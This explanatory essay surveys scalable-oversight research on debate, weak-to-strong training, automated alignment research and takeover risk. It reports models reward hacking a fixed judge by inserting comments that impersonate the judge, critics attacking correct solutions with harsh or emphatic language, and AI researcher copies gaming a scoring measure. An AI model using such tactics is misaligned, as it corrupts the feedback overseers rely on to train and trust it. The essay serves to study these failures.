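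The further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time.

In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics and counted gains in five of eight pairings. One of those gains, for the gpt-oss judge on mathematics, appears only when debate is compared with consultancy. The judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, but 0.750 when it read the solution with no further argument. Consultancy had misled the judge, while debate left its score almost unchanged.

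The update also suggests that judges relied heavily on the critic. On one measure, the larger Qwen judge's accuracy was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The cases the critic got wrong were probably harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, despite instructions to do so. Recchia and colleagues found much the same deference in people.

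A reader of the update objected that this was only a grader with extra help, not adversarial debate. The objection is fair because the critic was free to agree with the solution, and nothing in the set-up encouraged it to mislead the judge. The results therefore can't show how a judge would cope with a critic that tried to mislead it.

### Human judges who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned debaters to opposite sides. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing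 for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate about the statements they had to choose between, the share choosing the true one rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, 80 people questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, and the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

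These percentages alone are weak evidence. The debate group began below 50%, so even guessing again would have improved its score, and with 92 people a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The changes of mind are more convincing. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 switched to the true statement after the debate, while only four of the 38 who started out right switched to the false one. In the consultancy group, 16 people switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than in the debate group.

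When Carro and colleagues grouped judges of the same debate in threes and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

Results for model judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The experiment shows that a developer can't assume a model will respond to a debate as a person would. It doesn't show that people are better judges in general, because most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left debate little room to improve their accuracy and plenty of room to reduce it.

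### Training against a fixed judge

That matters because human judges are too slow for much of the training that developers want to do. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post about debate training at Google DeepMind, note that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens. They expect developers to have current models supply the reward for the next generation, which is called AI feedback. This gives the model in training a strong incentive to find whatever fools the judge.

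Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), tested whether an opponent can prevent this. A single Gemini model played both Alice, who solved competition mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticized Alice's solutions. A weaker Gemini model, which did not learn during training, judged each exchange eight separate times. If six verdicts favored Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. After training, a user would see only Alice's solution.

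For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice with the judge but without Bob, and separately with the true answers as the reward. In all runs except the latter, they used the true answers only for measurement.

Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, accuracy rose more slowly, reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

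Peak accuracy on problems held back from training was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between training without debate and using the true answers as the reward.

The stable judging matters more than those two points. A developer needs the true answers to know when to stop training, and someone training a model to do open-ended research wouldn't have them. They would see only a rising reward, which looks like progress, while further training made the model worse. With debate, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the true answers for much longer, so a developer who trained for too long would lose little.

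Some of this stability may come from slower learning. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. These differences alone could delay reward hacking, though they wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable.

The result also depends on a word limit on Bob's critiques, which Kenton and colleagues set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. In early experiments without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will teach players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. But a limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge also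 makes it harder for him to explain subtle mistakes, which the judge most needs help with.

Even with the limit, Bob was a flawed critic. It was told to confirm correct solutions but got more reward for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded. It found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but it also complained about the wording of problems and used bold text and capital letters for effect. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept lies from Bob because they keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob's role to that of an attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, but they say Bob fell short of this ideal, and they call the content of its critiques perhaps the most pressing limitation of the work.

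In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whichever side that favored. Bob improved slowly, although training had shown that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a lie, but the truth was hard to defend to this judge.

Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal from Alice after Bob's critique did help a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before its verdict and was limited to fewer than 50 words. The rebuttal raised that judge's accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without a rebuttal, but it didn't help the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training than the tests by Elasky and colleagues suggest, at least when the judge can't solve the problem alone.

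In a similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (*Research update*, 2026), the critic won by learning to condemn correct solutions in harsh language. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, even though the solutions kept getting more accurate. In another approach, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, the models work together to find the point on which they disagree. Non-expert model judges were 62.1% accurate with this approach, compared with 49.2% with standard debate.

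In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier AI lab using these oversight protocols in production. Labs may still use them unannounced, since they don't publish everything about how they train their models. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe debate training as research they plan to continue. Their next steps are to reduce hacking by the critic and to try debate on tasks with no answer key.

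## Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

Unlike debate, which tries to improve a weak supervisor's labels, weak-to-strong training uses the labels despite their flaws. The supervisor labels examples as well as it can, and developers train a stronger model on those labels, hoping that it will learn the intended task and not the supervisor's mistakes.

A weak supervisor might be able to train a stronger model because the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of the many things the model has already learned are relevant to the task. For example, a model that can write complicated code has probably already learned a good deal about whether code does what a user asked for, so it doesn't need to learn anything about code from the labels.

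The answer depends largely on what kind of mistakes the supervisor's labels contain. Suppose a weak model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 20% of them wrong at random. The mislabelled reviews have nothing in common, so the simplest rule that roughly fits the labels is still whether the reviewer liked the film. But suppose the 20% are all sarcastic reviews that the weak model took literally. A strong model can then fit every label by learning whether a review contains words of praise. The training will teach it to ignore sarcasm, even if it is able to recognise it.

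### Small models as teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the initial training of the largest used roughly ten million times as much computing as that of the smallest.

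Their measure of success, performance gap recovered, is now standard in this research:

(trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on ground truth − weak teacher)

Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time and its student 72%, and the same student would reach 80% if trained on correct answers. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 percentage points, so its score is 0.6. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that matches its accuracy when trained on correct answers scores 1. A student with a score of 0.6 can still make many mistakes, and this one gets 28% of the questions wrong. Calculating the score requires the correct answers, so researchers can use it to compare methods, but a supervisor can't use it to find out whether a method has worked on a task that nobody can check.

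Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of two-option questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modeling, it had to predict which of several ChatGPT responses people had preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered by simply training on the weak labels | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence |
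| Chess | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Training models of intermediate size along the way |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the task's text without the labels |

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every pairing, even though training rewarded them for agreeing with them. But reward modeling, the task closest to what developers would need weak supervision for, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that simply training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

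The largest improvement came from adding a confidence term to the training objective. Ordinary training pushes the student towards the teacher's label on every example. The added term also pushes the student to be more certain of its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical score on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term made small students slightly worse, which makes sense because favouring its own answers helps a student only if it is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher.

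"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested bootstrapping, in which a small model trains a slightly larger one, which then trains a larger one still. In chess, using two intermediate models improved the results considerably, especially for the largest students. Bootstrapping barely helped on the language tasks and didn't help with reward modeling.

### Why students copy mistakes

A student that trained on unlimited examples would imitate its teacher perfectly and score 0. The experiments worked partly because training stopped long before that. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the examples. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the score on language tasks and 5 on reward modeling. But finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues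 met the same difficulty when they trained a model against a fixed judge.

A perfect student would agree with its teacher only when the teacher was right. The students often agreed noticeably more than that, so they must have shared some of the teacher's errors. The confidence term reduced this excess agreement. More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

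*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds much the same limits mathematically. Its bounds on the student's error depend mainly on how good the teacher is and how closely training fits the student to the teacher's labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student trained to predict a quantity has a lower error than its teacher by at least the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 on the relevant measure and the disagreement is 3, the student's error is at most 7. This result is appealing because a developer can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers. But a student can also disagree with its teacher by making new mistakes, and the result assumes this doesn't happen.

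Burns and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that these results would carry over to human supervisors. The first is that human errors may be much easier to imitate. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. GPT-4's training did not similarly prepare it to predict a much smaller model's mistakes. If people reward a superhuman model for answers they agree with, it could learn simply to predict their opinions.

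The second is that GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, so the weak labels had to bring out a level of performance that was common in its training data. Nobody has written examples of superhuman performance to train a future model on, so any knowledge it has beyond what humans know may be harder to bring out.

Both differences make the experiment easier than the real problem, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on the real problem, though it is very hard to say by how much. The sarcasm example suggests that the size of the overestimate depends less on how many mistakes people make than on whether those mistakes follow a pattern, as human mistakes often do.

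### Handing the research to Claude

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in which AI systems tried to raise this score. First, two human researchers spent seven days adapting four of the most promising existing methods. Their teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Their best score on a set of chat tasks was 0.23.

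Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had a place to run code, a forum for sharing results with the others, and a server that scored any method it submitted. The researchers gave each copy a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start, and otherwise let it choose its own experiments. The score reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

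Without the vague suggestions, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. A prescribed sequence of steps also hurt their performance badly, because it stopped them from trying experiments that needed few resources before ones that needed many.

The comparison between 0.23 and 0.97 isn't fair, because the two people had about a week each and started from published methods, while the nine copies had several times as many hours and could try any method. Whether the 0.97 result holds outside the setting that produced it is a more interesting question.

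Anthropic first tested the methods on new kinds of task. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement.

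One reason may be that the server used the correct answers to calculate each score. Even without seeing those answers, the copies of Claude could submit many methods, keep whatever scored well, and end up with one that suited these particular models and questions. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against the correct answers many times, but they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. Anthropic similarly suggests that future AI researchers test their ideas on several kinds of data as they go.

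Anthropic disqualified some entries for gaming the measure. It could do this because people could still understand what the methods did, which Anthropic warns may not always be true.

The result is still impressive. It shows that when a problem has a clear score and experiments are cheap, many attempts can make up for not knowing which ideas are promising. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem like this and says that most alignment problems are much less neat.

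### Research that nobody can score

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research without such a score could produce results that are convincing but badly wrong, even if they did not intend to sabotage the work.

They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge poorly. Deciding what an experiment implies about a future model is often such a task, whereas proving a theorem is not, because experts can agree on whether a proof is right. The Sonnet 4 trial is a small example. Anthropic thinks the disappointing result may reflect a simple scoring method and its having tried only one idea. A sceptic could just as reasonably say that the method was fitted to two small models, and no score can show which explanation is right.

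Bowkis and colleagues imagine each generation of AI helping to decide whether the next is safe. Researchers can't test safety directly by releasing a dangerous system, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to combine that evidence into one estimate of the risk, which can be wrong even if every individual result is correct.

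Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Someone who assumes independence would then underestimate the risk a hundredfold. Using AIs as researchers could make this worse, because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share blind spots.

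Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI. The most convincing is that training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an AI doing research might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

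Science usually recovers from bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because researchers might discover a mistake only by releasing a dangerous system. This argument is hypothetical and is strongest for very capable systems, since developers can still make mistakes with weaker ones and learn from them.

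Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. The first is to train AI systems on research that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to research that they can't. Anthropic similarly suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could train AI researchers for less clearly defined work. But nobody could calculate the gap recovered on that work, so developers would have to predict whether the training had succeeded. The second is to improve the supervision itself, with methods such as debate and recursive reward modeling. Bowkis and colleagues write that these may not work either, because the methods have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related.

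### How far could oversight reach?

In bootstrapping, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This offers some hope that no single step has to be very large. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how reliable such a chain would be when the stronger model is an opponent. Smaller steps are safer, but they make the chain longer, so it has more places to fail. With a 90% chance of success at each step, a five-step chain would succeed only 59% of the time.

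"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger model in four games. It measures the gap in their general capability in Elo points, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. At a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors hidden in code, and 9.4% for a war game. The rates fell further as the gap widened. These games differ greatly from real oversight, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. The differences between them are more useful, since they suggest that how large a capability gap oversight can handle depends heavily on the task.

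Researchers who have thought about this for years still disagree sharply. In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate method, argued about it in public with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about controlling superhuman AI. According to a transcript, Yudkowsky said he expected that neither current human institutions nor any much like them could align such systems. Irving held his hand high when asked to show by its height how much he disagreed.

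Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a promising experiment on a small model wouldn't refute it. Even if a method exists, the people racing to build these systems could fail to find it or use it properly. Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky even though he doesn't think today's methods are good enough. His paper with Bowkis treats the gaps in debate and in generalization as open research problems, which is a reason to work on them rather than to think them hopeless.

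In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced scalable oversight, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow (Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the risk of AI taking over in that year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. His main short-term worry is that AI increasingly automates its own development, so capabilities could improve very quickly. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him on this at greater length.

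In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will solve the remaining problems while models are improving rapidly, but people would then be relying on automated alignment research when they had the least time to check it. Christiano also doubts that developers' risk assessments are mature enough to show when things are going wrong, or that their security is good enough to let them slow down without someone stealing the technology. He wants them to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets.
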